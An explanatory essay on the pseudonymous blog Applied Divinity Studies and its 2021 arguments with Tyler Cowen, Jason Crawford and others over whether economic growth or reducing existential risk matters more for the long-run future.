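# Applied Divinity Studies on Progress Studies and Effective Altruism

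## Two movements and a pseudonymous blog, 2019 to spring 2021

Applied Divinity Studies (ADS) is a pseudonymous blog that began during the Covid-19 lockdowns of 2020. Its author, who uses the same name, wrote from inside two overlapping movements. People in progress studies study what causes scientific, technological and economic progress and how to speed it up. People in effective altruism (EA) use evidence and reasoning to find where money and work do the most good. Both movements attract people who care about the very long run, but progress writers mostly conclude that the world needs faster economic growth, while a large part of EA concludes that preventing human extinction comes first. In *The moral foundations of progress*, Applied Divinity Studies (2021) asked which of these priorities follows from caring about the long run.

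### Progress studies and the Great Stagnation

Progress studies got its name in July 2019, when Patrick Collison, chief executive of the payments company Stripe, and Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, published "We Need a New Science of Progress" in *The Atlantic*. They observed that many scholars already studied parts of the subject, but in separate fields, and that hardly anyone had the job of combining their work or turning it into advice. They wanted a discipline more like medicine than biology, which would find out why some places and institutions advance faster than others and then try to improve the slower ones.

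Jason Crawford, a former software engineer and start-up founder, had been writing about the history of technology since 2017 on a blog called *The Roots of Progress*. He began working on the blog full time soon after the *Atlantic* article, and it became one of the movement's main meeting points.

Much of the movement's urgency came from a worry about stagnation. In a passage that Demski and Ravid quote in an online reference entry on the subject, Crawford defined the "stagnation hypothesis" as the claim that scientific, technological and economic progress has slowed significantly since about 1970. He named the investor Peter Thiel and the economists Robert Gordon and Cowen as its promoters. Gordon thinks the great inventions of the past are unlikely to be repeated, but Cowen, whose 2011 book *The Great Stagnation* gave the slowdown its usual name, thought it would pass. In December 2020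 he called the book optimistic on Marginal Revolution (2020), the blog he writes with the economist Alex Tabarrok. He had argued that the next big thing, the internet, had already arrived, that institutions had yet to reorganise around it, and that the stagnation would end within twenty years.

Nintil's *The Great Stagnation*, a sceptical post from another blog in the same circle, proposes leaving open the question of whether science or technology has stagnated, because people who want more good results from fewer inputs can work on specific problems without settling it. ADS did care about the answer, and the first argument they started was about stagnation.

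### Effective altruism and existential risk

EA began with attempts to compare charities. GiveWell, started in 2007, estimates how much good charities do per dollar and recommends the few that do best, such as distributors of bed nets against malaria. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill set up Giving What We Can in Oxford in 2009. It asks its members to pledge at least a tenth of their income. The moral argument behind both organizations draws heavily on the philosopher Peter Singer. He argued that anyone would wade into a pond to save a drowning child, even if it ruined their shoes, and that a child on another continent whom a similar sacrifice could save has the same claim to help.

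Over the following decade, many effective altruists extended the argument from people who are far away to people who are not yet born. If future people count as much as people alive now, and there may be vastly more of them, then improving the very long-run future becomes a leading moral priority. This view, called longtermism, draws attention to existential risk (x-risk), the risk of human extinction or some other permanent loss of humanity's potential. Effective altruists usually compare options by expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. When the future at stake is large enough, even a small reduction in the chance of extinction has a higher expected value than nearly anything else money can buy.

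In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about one in six, a figure that later arguments relied on. He judged the largest risk to be artificial intelligence that does not share human aims, at one in ten, and put engineered pandemics at one in thirty and all natural risks together at about one in ten thousand. These figures are Ord's considered judgement and were not calculated from a model. He warned that each could easily be three times too high or too low.

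In comments on LessWrong, a forum whose readership overlaps with EA's, ADS explained under the account name AppliedDivinityStudies that they had taken Ord's estimates at face value, as an input to an argument about something else. They said they considered the risk from AI important but had nothing particularly smart to say about it, and expected any contribution of theirs to be more abstract and philosophical.

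### Cowen's moral case for growth

A year before the *Atlantic* article, Cowen had set out an ethical theory that prioritises economic growth in *Stubborn Attachments* (2018), published by Stripe's publishing arm. He argued that societies should maximise the rate of sustainable growth, respect human rights as close to absolute constraints, and not discount the well-being of future people merely because it lies in the future. His preferred measure of growth, "Wealth Plus", adds leisure, work done at home and the amenities of the natural environment to gross domestic product.

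The argument depends on compounding. An economy that grows at 1 percent a year is about 2.7 times as large after one century and roughly 7 times as large after two. At 2 percent a year, it is about 7.2 times as large after one century and roughly 52 times as large after two. A policy that slightly raises the growth rate therefore does little for people now but a great deal for their distant descendants.

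How much those descendants' gains count depends on the discount rate, the percentage by which a benefit loses value for each year of delay. At 5 percent a year, one life today counts as much as about 39 billion lives five hundred years from now, and hardly any long-run project could be justified. Cowen found that absurd. With a zero discount rate, a benefit in the far future counts as much as the same benefit today, and the gains from compounding outweigh nearly everything else in the moral calculation. Cowen kept rights separate from that calculation, so nobody may commit an atrocity to increase growth.

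This puts Cowen closer to the longtermists than his enthusiasm for growth might suggest. Like them, he refuses to discount the future. He also specified "sustainable" growth because growth stops compounding if civilisation collapses, and he asked his readers to care about stability as well as speed. ADS would later press him on how much speed to give up for how much stability.

### How the blog began and how it worked

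ADS explained how the blog began in an interview for *Browser Interviews*, a series from The Browser, a newsletter that recommends articles. The interview is undated but evidently took place in 2021. They said the blog's name came directly out of a multi-year existential crisis that was possibly still going on. They credited lockdown with the blog itself, because being stuck indoors with little company freed them from the social pressure that would otherwise have stopped them, and they doubted that they could have started at any other time. Writing under a pseudonym kept the pressure off, because the people they met at parties didn't know what they did and so could have no opinion of it.

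The blog had its own domain and a small email list. It was not hosted on Substack, though one of its first pieces was about that newsletter platform. Most readers arrived because somebody with a larger following shared a post, and ADS said openly that they had got these shares by sending cold emails to people whose newsletters and feeds they wanted to appear in. They thought getting shared depended less on talent than on knowing what a community was already talking about, and they had spent years reading before they started writing. They learned from Cowen's blog which questions were worth raising, though they disagreed with many of his answers.

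That way of finding readers shaped ADS's method. A good post can spread widely while a bad one goes mostly unnoticed, so a blogger should try many ideas and accept that some will be wrong. ADS allowed themselves to speculate, but not to cite false statistics, leave out crucial details or argue in bad faith. Before publishing a piece on the economist Ashish Arora's research, for instance, they sent Arora the draft to check that they had not misread the work. The resulting rigour was, in their words, "not super super high, but it's consistently defensible".

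They held a similar view of life, which they summed up as "Be as weird as possible without destroying the world." The altruistic case for it resembles an investor's case for a diversified portfolio. A connected world copies the experiments that work, so everyone gains from them, while the losses from failed experiments fall mostly on the people who tried them. ADS noted that this assumes a mechanism, such as markets, that spreads good novelties and not bad ones. It also assumes that failures stay small, which would not hold for a technology that could kill everyone. This is presumably why the slogan includes "without destroying the world."

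### A subculture, and a critique of its optimists

Collison and Cowen had called for a science of progress, but ADS wrote on the blog, and repeated to The Browser, that no such science existed yet. ADS called Progress Studies a subculture, and meant this kindly. They argued that fields tend to begin as odd social clubs and become formal later, and that Silicon Valley had been a cultural moment before anyone there wrote software. They were impressed by how easy this club was to enter. Cowen's and Collison's email addresses were public, and a stranger with a good blog post could get a reply and perhaps change a founder's mind.

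ADS tried it out in December 2020, when optimism about technology was high. On Marginal Revolution, Cowen listed possible signs that the Great Stagnation was ending, including the new mRNA vaccines, the language model GPT-3, DeepMind's work on protein folding and steady gains in solar power. Caleb Watney, then director of innovation policy at the Progressive Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, had written "Cracks in the Great Stagnation" and discussed it on a Mercatus Center podcast, *Caleb Watney on Cracks in the Great Stagnation*. The economist Noah Smith had started an openly techno-optimist newsletter, Noahpinion. ADS wrote what they later called a "somewhat harsh critique" of several such optimists, including Watney.

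The contents survive in Smith's long reply, Noahpinion's *Answering the Techno-Pessimists (complete)*. Smith does not give the title of the post he is answering, but it discusses both him and Watney and is almost certainly the December critique. ADS argued that, to be consistent, anyone who had believed in stagnation a few years earlier because of certain data needed to show what in the data had changed. Solar power was their best example. Its price had fallen from $1.68 to $0.88 a watt around 2012 and from $0.55 to $0.46 around 2017, yet the stagnation hypothesis had remained convincing. ADS asked why one more year of the same decline should count against it. They added that life expectancy in the United States had risen slightly but was still on a plateau, that productivity growth had been slowing for decades, and that the easy discoveries in science seemed to be gone.

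Smith had a good reply about life expectancy. The plateau was almost entirely American, and other rich countries with much the same medical technology kept gaining years, so technology is unlikely to be the cause. He also argued that a fall in the price of solar does nothing for an economy until people build the panels. In 2019 solar supplied only about 3 percent of the world's electricity, too little to affect any national statistic. But solar was growing exponentially, so its share would rise, and cutting the cost of power by half or two-thirds would raise productivity in a way that cutting it by 3 percent would not. He added, drawing on *Stubborn Attachments*, that for anyone who values future people, sustaining productivity over the long run matters more than a brief jump, so an energy supply that does not run out is progress in itself. The solar argument explains how a steady trend can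 have a sudden effect, but it places that effect in the future. It is therefore a better answer to ADS for Smith, who was predicting a good decade, than for anyone who thought the stagnation had already begun to end.

The argument over productivity is harder to settle. Economists commonly write output as Y = A·K^α·L^β, where K is capital, L is labour, and α and β are fixed numbers that set how much each contributes. A is total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the inputs do not explain. Its slower growth in recent decades is the main evidence for stagnation. Smith pointed out that TFP reflects much besides technology. An ageing workforce, a levelling-off in education, heavier regulation or a shift of spending from goods to services can all lower it even when inventors are as productive as ever. He also cited the economists Nicholas Crafts and Terence Mills, who found that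 recent TFP trends predict the next ten years poorly, and that forecasts based on them would have missed both the slowdown of the 1970s and the revival of the 1990s.

So slow TFP growth does not prove that technology is stagnating, and ADS had relied on it too heavily. But Smith also said there was a fair chance of a technological boom in the 2020s that TFP would fail to show. Slow TFP growth, the most obvious evidence against his optimism, could then no longer disprove it. This makes it more pressing to answer ADS's original question of what evidence would distinguish this year from the last ten.

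Cowen was almost certain that stagnation had ended in the biomedical sciences, but he conceded that he was much less sure about the rest of the economy and credited ADS with "some pointed questions" on the matter. According to ADS, Watney shared the critique on Twitter and subscribed to the blog, and the two stayed in touch. ADS took this as a sign of how much goodwill the subculture had. This is a single episode, told by the person who benefited from it, but Cowen's link and Smith's four-part reply also suggest goodwill.

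### What ADS made of effective altruism

When the interviewer for The Browser suggested that EA attracts scrupulous and rather anxious people, ADS agreed and thought these traits helped make its arguments persuasive. In ADS's view, people join an artistic subculture because they like its mood, but EA's intellectual arguments persuade only people who feel that the world might actually end, are willing to follow the multiplication where it leads, and care about strangers in distant countries.

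They also contrasted effective altruists with start-up founders. Effective altruists, they said, believe by default in the efficient markets hypothesis, the theory that prices already reflect what is known and that nobody should expect to find easy money. A founder has to believe the opposite, because no start-up would have a reason to exist if Google were already pursuing every good idea.

This is only half right as a description of EA. GiveWell's case is that very cheap ways to save lives go unfunded, which implies an enormous inefficiency. The contrast better fits how effective altruists have thought about careers. Someone who takes a job that an equally good candidate would otherwise have filled has added little to the world, so the obvious good jobs are, in this sense, already taken. ADS made this argument in the same interview and noted that EA had backed away from it in practice.

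ADS had already suggested that EA depends on temperament in "Why Hasn't Effective Altruism Grown Since 2015?", published in March 2021. The money that GiveWell directed to charities had risen sharply in 2015 and then levelled off. Grants by Open Philanthropy, a large EA funder, and Google searches for "effective altruism" had both peaked in 2017. ADS considered several explanations and ended with a speculative one, that the disposition may be more or less innate and nearly everyone who had it had already heard of the movement by 2015. ADS had taken to EA at once and had never converted a friend.

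Katja Grace, who runs the research group AI Impacts, objected that there was little here to explain. She argued that the first two figures were largely the same, because GiveWell's jump in 2015 was mostly Open Philanthropy's money, which came from one couple, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. The couple's giving was therefore a poor measure of how many effective altruists there were, and the membership of Giving What We Can had grown about sevenfold since 2015. In a follow-up, ADS accepted nearly all of this. They also reported that Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation was deliberately holding back until its advisers could place more money well, and that EA organisations had chosen to recruit fewer, more committed people. They still asked the narrower question of why heavy spending on growth had not shown up in some of the measures. Their rule about statistics was meant to prevent mistakes like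 double-counting a funder, though they corrected this one publicly and at length.

The plateau in funding did not last either. Max Avar, a commenter on the EA Forum, later compared the essay with GiveWell's report for 2021, which put the funds it raised that year at $595 million, up from $293 million in 2020. The increase shows that funding had not reached a ceiling. For the reason Grace had given, it does not show that the number of effective altruists doubled. It also does not test the guess about temperament.

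ADS also wrote in the follow-up that EA had neglected academic macroeconomics. As proof, they offered a paper on existential risk and economic growth that Leopold Aschenbrenner had written as an undergraduate and that EA's career advisers were already citing. By May, ADS had taken up the subject themselves.

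## The May 2021 essay on growth and survival

On 15 May 2021 ADS published "The Moral Foundations of Progress", a 34-page review of Cowen's *Stubborn Attachments*. Cowen linked to it on his blog, called it "excellent and thought-provoking" and quoted the passage containing its central argument. The philosopher Agnes Callard had earlier made a different criticism, reading the book as a defence of the status quo. Cowen replied in Cato Unbound's *We Have Lost Our Way in a Fundamental Manner* (2019) that there was no reason to think the status quo already maximises sustainable growth. ADS instead questioned whether Cowen's own refusal to discount the future justifies making growth the goal.

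### From the value of the future to the cost of delay

Applied Divinity Studies called Cowen's principle the "Atemporal argument". If a benefit is worth the same whenever it occurs, the value of the future depends on how long it lasts and how good it is. A civilisation that survives for a million years lasts ten thousand times as long as one that dies after a century. Even a modest chance of the longer future therefore outweighs everything that could happen in the shorter one.

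Cowen's case for growth relies on compounding, and ADS assumed that compounding eventually stops at a "saturation" point, when civilisation has grown as far as it can. After that point, fast-growing and slow-growing civilisations are equally rich and differ only in when they got there. Suppose the limit is an economy a trillion times the size of today's. The world would reach it in about 1,400 years at 2 percent annual growth, and in about 935 years at 3 percent. The faster path gains roughly 460 years of full prosperity, which is a great deal to the people alive in those years but less than 0.05 percent of a million-year future.

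Extinction before saturation loses all of it. ADS relied on "Astronomical Waste", a 2003 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, for the size of the difference. Bostrom concluded that a utilitarian should put safety before speed, even though every second before people settle space wastes energy from stars that could have supported an enormous number of lives. People today can change the date of settlement by years or decades, whereas galaxies last for billions of years. On his estimate, lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years, because one percent of even one billion years is ten million.

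### The timescale example

ADS illustrated the point with three possible lifespans for humanity: at most 100 years, at most 1,000 years, and a million years or more. They first gave each a probability of one third. They then gave 99 percent to 1,000 years and 1 percent to a million, and wrote that "the math will still work out". The quoted passage doesn't include totals, but readers can easily calculate them by assuming that every year is worth the same and each civilisation lasts exactly as long as the figure given.

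| Lifespan | Expected years, equal credence | Share of total | Expected years, 99% and 1% | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 33 | 0.01% | 0 | 0% |
| 1,000 years | 333 | 0.1% | 990 | 9% |
| 1,000,000 years | 333,333 | 99.9% | 10,000 | 91% |

The probability of the million-year future would have to fall to about one in a thousand before the thousand-year future mattered as much. ADS presented the example as a naive one, and it is coarse, with nothing between a thousand years and a million. But it fits how they like to work, because a future with a 1 percent probability holds 91 percent of the expected value. They told The Browser that they look for ideas that would have important implications if true, and only then ask whether they are true.

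Counting every year equally cannot measure the value of growth, since the purpose of growth is to make later years better than earlier ones. The assumption most favorable to growth is that years before saturation are worth nothing and years after it are worth the full amount. Under that assumption, reaching saturation a century sooner adds 100 full years, which is 0.01 percent of a million-year future but about 14 percent of a 700-year one.

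Under the same assumption, lowering the chance of an early extinction by one percentage point is worth about one percent of the future that would otherwise follow. If that future lasts a million years, the reduction is worth 10,000 years, a hundred times as much as the century of acceleration. If it lasts 700 years, the reduction is worth only seven years, far less than the acceleration.

ADS's second set of probabilities weakens their argument. With a 99 percent chance of a thousand-year future and a 1 percent chance of a million-year one, the expected future is 10,990 years long, so a percentage point of safety is worth about 110 years, barely more than the century of acceleration. ADS were right that the far future still holds most of the expected value, but safety no longer beats growth by an astronomical margin. The two now have effects of about the same size, so the choice depends on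 which is easier to achieve. A reader who thinks a million-year future is merely possible has a much weaker reason to drop growth than one who thinks it likely.

### What the conclusion depends on

Even a very small discount rate would undo the argument. At 0.1 percent a year, an endless series of equally good years is worth about as much as 1,000 undiscounted years, so nothing beyond the next few millennia matters much. Cowen rejects discounting for time alone, but he can discount for the chance that civilisation will not survive to enjoy the benefit. A constant yearly risk of extinction has the same mathematical effect as a discount rate.

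Nick Whitaker, a member of the progress community, gave an example in *The Crux*, an essay on what divides the two movements. If the chance of extinction is 0.1 percent every year, humanity has about a 90 percent chance of surviving the next century, about a 37 percent chance of surviving a thousand years, and effectively no chance of surviving a million. On average it has a thousand years left, and removing all of this century's risk would add only about a hundred more. Work on existential risk has the huge value Bostrom gave it only if the yearly risk eventually falls to almost nothing, perhaps because people spread to other planets or learn to control their most dangerous technologies.

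This is a serious gap in any argument that goes straight from "extinction is possible this century" to "preventing it saves a million years". ADS's example partly fills it. Someone can think risk will very likely stay high and still give a 1 percent chance to a future in which it falls away. Averaging the two into one yearly risk would hide the safe future, which holds most of the expected value. But the 1 percent still has to be justified by something other than the arithmetic.

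Whether each year, or each life, should count equally is a separate question from discounting. Larger and happier populations in the far future would strengthen ADS's conclusion, and miserable ones would reverse it. Commenting on the EA Forum as AppliedDivinityStudies, ADS answered the worry that the future might not be good. They wrote that longtermists can also work to steer it, for instance by preventing a stable totalitarian state. They added that while people remain so unsure of the future's value, they should avoid extinction to have time to find out, "rather than getting locked in by a vague sense we have today". This is a good reason to leave the choice to later generations, but someone who thinks a terrible future is more likely than a good one may reasonably doubt that those generations would be able to make it.

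ADS also defended adding up benefits and harms across very many people. They would rather one person were punched in the gut than ten in the arm, and their preference stays the same when both groups are ten times larger. When the groups become too large to imagine, they attribute the difficulty to the limits of their imagination and still rely on multiplication. They added that the number of possible future lives is unfathomably large but, on their loose understanding of mainstream physics, finite, so the totals are at least well defined.

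None of this shows that it is good to bring additional people into existence. Someone can value people born in the year 3000 as much as people born today and still hold that nobody is wronged if those future people are never born. On this view, extinction is terrible for those it kills, but the trillions of lives that never happen are not a further loss. Bostrom considered a version of this view at the end of "Astronomical Waste" and allowed that it makes speed more important, because people alive now might benefit from advanced medicine only if it arrives in time. Cowen's Atemporal argument does not settle whether lives that never happen count as a loss, and if they don't, ADS's comparison between delay and extinction is much weaker.

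The argument depends as much on the assumption that growth ends as on the refusal to discount the future. Without a limit, the gap in output between 1 and 2 percent growth would keep compounding. If well-being rose in step with output, faster growth would eventually outweigh any fixed improvement in the odds of survival. There are physical reasons to expect a limit, and ADS's argument doesn't require it to come soon. Ten thousand years of growth would take up only 1 percent of a million-year future.

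Critics call an argument Pascalian when an enormous prize makes up for almost any improbability, after Blaise Pascal's wager that it is rational to believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. ADS shared some of this unease. They were troubled by probabilities that are both tiny and very uncertain, such as the chance that a year of their own life spent on AI safety would prevent a catastrophe, but not by small probabilities where many past trials fix the odds. An estimate of the AI safety chance might multiply five quantities, each uncertain by a factor of ten, and ADS called the result "just really horrendous". At the extremes, such an estimate spans a factor of 100,000.

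The doubt applies more to an individual's decision than to the essay's ranking of priorities. Ord's estimate for the coming century, though rough, is far from tiny. The tiny number is the estimate of how much one career or donation would change it. Progress studies has the same difficulty, since nobody can say with much confidence how much one researcher or reform raises the world's growth rate over centuries. Unlike human extinction, though, growth has a long statistical record to learn from.

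Whitaker built a case in which the two ways of thinking give opposite answers. A cautious set of policies gives 1 percent growth and a 2 percent chance of surviving the next thousand years. Without those policies, growth is 2.5 percent and the chance of survival is 1 percent. Survivors go on to found a stable civilisation across the galaxy. By expected value the cautious policies are far better, because they double the chance of the galactic future. Yet the most likely outcome under either choice is extinction, and by the end of the thousand years the fast-growing economy would be about 2.5 million times as large as the cautious one. Whitaker reported, from conversation, that Cowen regards bets on futures with less than a 2 percent chance as Pascalian. Whitaker added that Cowen might also dismiss the choice as too remote from any that people actually face. Expected value gives no reason to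 set the cutoff at 2 percent rather than 1 or 5.

### Whether growth itself lowers the risk

ADS's essay also discussed the claim that stagnation is more dangerous than growth. If that is true, someone could accept the whole case for focusing on the far future and still work on growth. Peter Thiel made a political version of this claim at an early EA conference, where he said that a rich world that keeps stagnating is on a one-way path to apocalypse, while one that innovates has at least a chance of surviving.

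Another version is economic. In a passage Cowen had quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Stagnation is the real risk* (2020), Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that people value life more as they grow richer and so spend more on protecting it. On this argument, faster growth brings the shift to safety sooner and lowers the total chance of a catastrophe.

Whether faster growth makes extinction less likely depends largely on whether the danger comes with the passing of time or with new technology. If a dangerous period lasts 200 years and carries a 0.2 percent chance of extinction each year, the total risk is about 33 percent. If growth gets humanity through it in 100 years at the same yearly risk, the total falls to about 18 percent. But if doubling the speed also doubles the yearly risk, because dangerous inventions arrive twice as fast, the total stays at about 33 percent. The risk of an asteroid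 strike comes with time, while the risk of an engineered virus comes largely with new technology. By Ord's estimates, most of this century's risk comes from technologies that people are still developing, so we can't assume that faster growth would lower the total.

Whitaker made a different objection. Even if Aschenbrenner is right, a world that will eventually spend heavily on safety still benefits when some people start early, and those who want to should. Supporters of the argument may also not notice that if growth is valued for its effect on survival, it has to compete with every other way of improving the odds, such as better biosecurity.

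About two weeks after the essay appeared, *Progress studies vs. longtermist EA* (Max_Daniel, 2021) compared the two movements on the EA Forum, and ADS gave their own verdict in stages in the discussion. On 2 June they wrote that there were compelling arguments on the progress side which they had not seen anyone make. One was that if researchers in the United States and Britain did not advance quickly in AI, less careful actors might overtake them. Two days later they answered that this danger was a reason to work very fast on safe AI and very hard on international cooperation, which is much narrower than a reason for growth in general.

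Peter Hartree, another participant in Max_Daniel's discussion, had read the essay as noncommittal on stagnation and risk, and asked whether that was ADS's view. In October, ADS confirmed that it was. They wrote that the essay's upshot was "eh", and that some arguments for growth based on existential risk were plausible but not "overly compelling". This is less enthusiastic than the comment of 2 June, though ADS did not say that they had changed their mind.

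ADS thought the answer depended on the kind of progress. A cheap malaria vaccine is very unlikely to lead to superintelligence within a couple of decades. If AI was about a century away, however, there was more reason to worry about growth, presumably because growth would have time to speed up its development. Many effective altruists favour differential technological development, which means speeding up technologies that reduce risk and slowing down those that increase it. ADS thought this depended on global coordination far more than its supporters tended to admit, since a country that slows down alone may fall behind.

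### What ADS wanted from progress studies

The passage Cowen quoted ends with a question: if existential risk is so important, "where does that leave progress?" ADS wanted people in progress studies to answer it in terms of their own stated values. Anyone who refuses to discount the future but still puts growth first has to say which part of the argument fails: the length of the future, the end of growth, the value of people not yet born or the use of small probabilities. By early June ADS had received several responses and found them all fairly limited. They wrote in Max_Daniel's discussion that the progress studies community "just is not reasoning very well about x-risk".

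They did not think the two movements had to end up far apart. They suspected that much of the disagreement came from the lack of any real "Applied Progress Studies" agenda, and that such an agenda might fit the aims of people worried about extinction surprisingly well. They proposed only one item for it, more high-skilled immigration. They wanted governments to widen access to visas and actively recruit scientists, especially from China and especially in AI, biotechnology, electrical engineering and physics.

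Recruiting scientists would probably raise growth in the countries that did it and could help careful laboratories stay ahead of careless ones. It would also speed up work in AI and biotechnology, the fields behind the two largest risks on Ord's list. Whether it makes the world safer therefore depends on how careful the receiving countries are and whether the countries losing scientists respond by cooperating or competing harder.

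## How progress-studies writers replied in 2021

ADS made their complaint about the progress community's reasoning in a comment on a post by Max Daniel, who thought the two movements mostly agreed. Daniel, a colleague of Ord's at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had published the post on the EA Forum on 31 May 2021. In his summary, both movements regard the Industrial Revolution as a huge gain for human well-being that most people underrate. Effective altruists would add the Manhattan Project and the hydrogen bomb to a list of history's most consequential developments, because they gave humanity the means to destroy itself. Progress writers fear that progress will stop, whereas longtermists tend to expect it to accelerate, mainly through AI, and fear that people will mismanage it.

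Crawford, commenting from the progress side, called this a good characterisation. Over the next few days he argued with ADS, Daniel and others about what follows from it. Cowen did not post in the thread, but several commenters reported his views or guessed at them.

### Cowen's seven hundred years

Cowen had praised the essay in public, and he also sent ADS comments. ADS shared these in Max_Daniel's thread, warning that they were paraphrasing heavily. By this account, Cowen accepted that the far future carries great weight in expected-value calculations, but thought the practical work of improving institutions still came before agonising over the philosophy. He also raised the danger of falling behind less cautious developers of AI. ADS answered this last point by calling for fast work on safe AI and hard work on international cooperation, but allowed that Cowen might count both as part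 of the progress agenda anyway.

If he does, the two are close on AI. The preference for institutions settles less of the disagreement, because a better institution might be one that approves new drugs faster or one that inspects dangerous laboratories more strictly. Anyone choosing between them still has to decide whether growth or safety matters more.

ADS cited notes by Nick Beckstead, a philosopher in the EA movement, from a 2014 conversation with Cowen. According to the notes, Cowen thought that people doing philosophical work on existential risk were largely wasting their time. ADS found this a bit harsh and hoped he would think better of more recent efforts, but agreed that EA needed to become more hands-on. Peter Hartree added a newer interview, in which Cowen told people to be builders and to pursue expected value without the "moral nervousness." This advice is more about temperament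 than priorities, since builders can also work on existential risk, for example by building systems to detect new pathogens.

Ben Eisenpress, another commenter, thought the real difference was the time horizon. In a talk at Stanford, Cowen had guessed that advanced civilisation would last another 600 or 700 years. He later put the figure at 700 or 800 and called it semi-joking but also semi-serious. If civilisation lasts only that long, a higher growth rate is worth a great deal, and the future is too short to justify always choosing the safest course. Eisenpress could see no other way to accept a zero discount rate and still prioritise anything besides preventing extinction.

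Cowen's guess implies a risk close to Ord's estimate. If civilisation lasts 700 years on average and the danger is the same every year, the chance that it ends within the next century is about 13 percent. Ord's one in six is about 17 percent, and if that risk recurred every century, civilisation would last about 550 years on average. They were not estimating quite the same thing, since an advanced civilisation could collapse and later recover, but they seem to have had similar views of the coming century. They differed over whether people can ever reduce the risk. Cowen's case for growth depends on people being able to reduce it barely or not at all, and a semi-joking estimate is weak support for that.

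Hartree doubted that Cowen had overlooked anything. He suggested that Cowen, like Thiel, might fear the politics of a stagnant economy more than other long-term thinkers did, or that he might be "Straussian", choosing his public message for its effects. Cowen agreed that the world should spend more on reducing existential risk. Early drafts of *Stubborn Attachments* said more about it, but he cut that material after the judge Richard Posner and others began writing on the subject. Hartree suspected that Cowen wanted most people to work on growth and a minority to work on survival, and that he worried about making the culture more pessimistic about technology.

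That division of labour is consistent, and far more people can help an economy grow than can help prevent extinction. But anyone who defends it this way accepts ADS's point about which matters more and disagrees only about how many people should work on each. This reading of Cowen is also hard to test, because if he wrote for effect, his writings are poor evidence of what he thought. His remarks to the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel are a plainer answer to ADS. He said that an obsession with settling galaxies would be another Pascal's wager, in which nothing about the present world matters much, and that he wanted a way of thinking that works for people here on earth. He called this an intuition and admitted that the argument he was resisting might be right.

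### Crawford on what anyone can change

Unlike Cowen, with his short horizon, Crawford wanted civilisation to last for millions or billions of years, but he distrusted the arithmetic that longtermists do with such numbers. In Max_Daniel's thread, he wrote that by this arithmetic an action with a one-in-a-million chance of affecting 10^15 future people is worth a billion lives, and that he found such calculations very suspect.

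ADS shared the suspicion but replied that even if Ord's one in six is right only to an order of magnitude, it is far from one in a million. Crawford clarified that his one in a million was the difference in risk between two choices people could actually make, since every available choice carries some risk. He wanted to know what path would reduce the one in six, what people would give up by taking it instead of the path progress writers recommend, and how certain anyone could be of either answer, or even of whether the risk would go up or down. ADS conceded the point and knew of nobody who had really tried to estimate the chance that a particular research group would prevent a catastrophe.

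Crawford also suspected that the best protection might be to speed up progress, which would provide more knowledge, technology and wealth for dealing with a danger. He cited the physicist David Deutsch, who wrote that nearly all the civilisations destroyed in the past could have saved themselves with a little more knowledge. ADS thought this was true of societies at war with their neighbours. If one of them had put off the Bronze Age, a rival would have gone ahead and conquered it. ADS argued that a global catastrophe is different because the whole species can cooperate for the first time. If the United States and China agreed on AI, no third country would overtake them with a less careful approach. ADS called this difficult but feasible.

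Crawford also doubted whether safety work could succeed. He thought it much more obvious that people could add one or two percentage points to annual economic growth than that they could stop an AI catastrophe. Economists can study growth using history, data and theory, and governments can try a policy and correct it. An AI catastrophe lies almost entirely in the future, and people may not get a second chance to prevent one.

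Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, accepted part of this. He found it plausible that safety researchers were ten times more likely than growth researchers to discover too late that they had worked on the wrong things, but he thought a factor of a thousand was indefensible. Neither group can test its ideas directly, since nobody can build a superintelligent AI just to check whether it is safe, or try a policy on the whole world to see whether output rises. Both have to use substitutes, and Shah thought AI researchers had the better ones, since they can train a system today, try a safety proposal on it and see the result within hours or weeks. ADS added that safety might depend on the path developers take and be hard to add later. They compared this to fitting life support to a rocket that already has humanity on board and might take off as soon as it is finished.

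Shah made the stronger argument. He granted that economists have the historical record, but that record doesn't show how to reliably raise a rich country's growth by a percentage point or two. If it did, nobody would have needed to propose a new science of progress, and the Great Stagnation would be much less worrying.

### How long growth can last

Crawford also objected to talk of bringing progress forward by some number of years, because he cared about the growth rate. Max_Daniel answered that how much the growth rate matters depends on how long civilisation lasts. Over 500 years, an economy growing at 2 percent a year doubles about 14 times, and one growing at 3 percent doubles about 21 times. The seven extra doublings make the second economy more than 100 times as large as the first, roughly the factor that Daniel thought separated the world of 1900 from the present one. If civilisation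 ended then, the extra percentage point of growth would have been an enormous gain.

Over billions of years the growth rate hardly matters, because exponential growth has to stop. People can get only so much value from a unit of energy, and once they have used the energy nearby they must travel to find more. Nothing travels faster than light, so the volume they can reach grows at most with the cube of time. Between the thousandth and the two-thousandth year of such an expansion, the volume becomes eight times as large, while an economy growing at 2 percent a year would become about 400 million times as large.

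Daniel quoted two calculations to show how soon the limit arrives. The economist Robin Hanson calculated that current growth, continued for ten thousand years, would multiply the economy by 10^200. Our galaxy has about 10^70 atoms, so each atom would have to support the equivalent of 10^140 people at today's standard of living. Hanson's figure implies growth of about 4.7 percent a year. At 2 percent, the same growth would take about 23,000 years, which is still very short compared with a billion years.

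The physicist Tom Murphy did a similar calculation for energy. If demand for power keeps growing at its present rate, in about 400 years people will need all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, even with perfectly efficient collectors. They will need the Sun's entire output after 1,350 years and that of every star in the Milky Way after 2,450. The last step takes only 1,100 years because demand in this calculation grows tenfold every century, so in eleven centuries it grows by a factor of a hundred billion, which is roughly the number of stars in the galaxy.

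Crawford thought this argument had force but did not trust himself to extrapolate that far. He wrote that no one knows what people will have discovered by the time the economy is a trillion times its present size. They might be able to keep creating value without using more matter, if value lies in how things are arranged and there are vastly more possible arrangements than atoms. He asked whether people who think the far future matters as much morally as the present should still discount it because they know so little about it.

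Daniel agreed that he could be wrong about the physics, or about what he would value if he knew more. But he thought value needs some kind of information processing, and that a given amount of energy allows only so much of it. The chance of escaping this limit seemed to him so small that relying on it would be making the Pascalian bet that Crawford disliked. Crawford's two suggestions are also in tension, because if ignorance is a reason to give little weight to what happens thousands of years from now, it is equally a reason to give little weight to growth that lasts that long.

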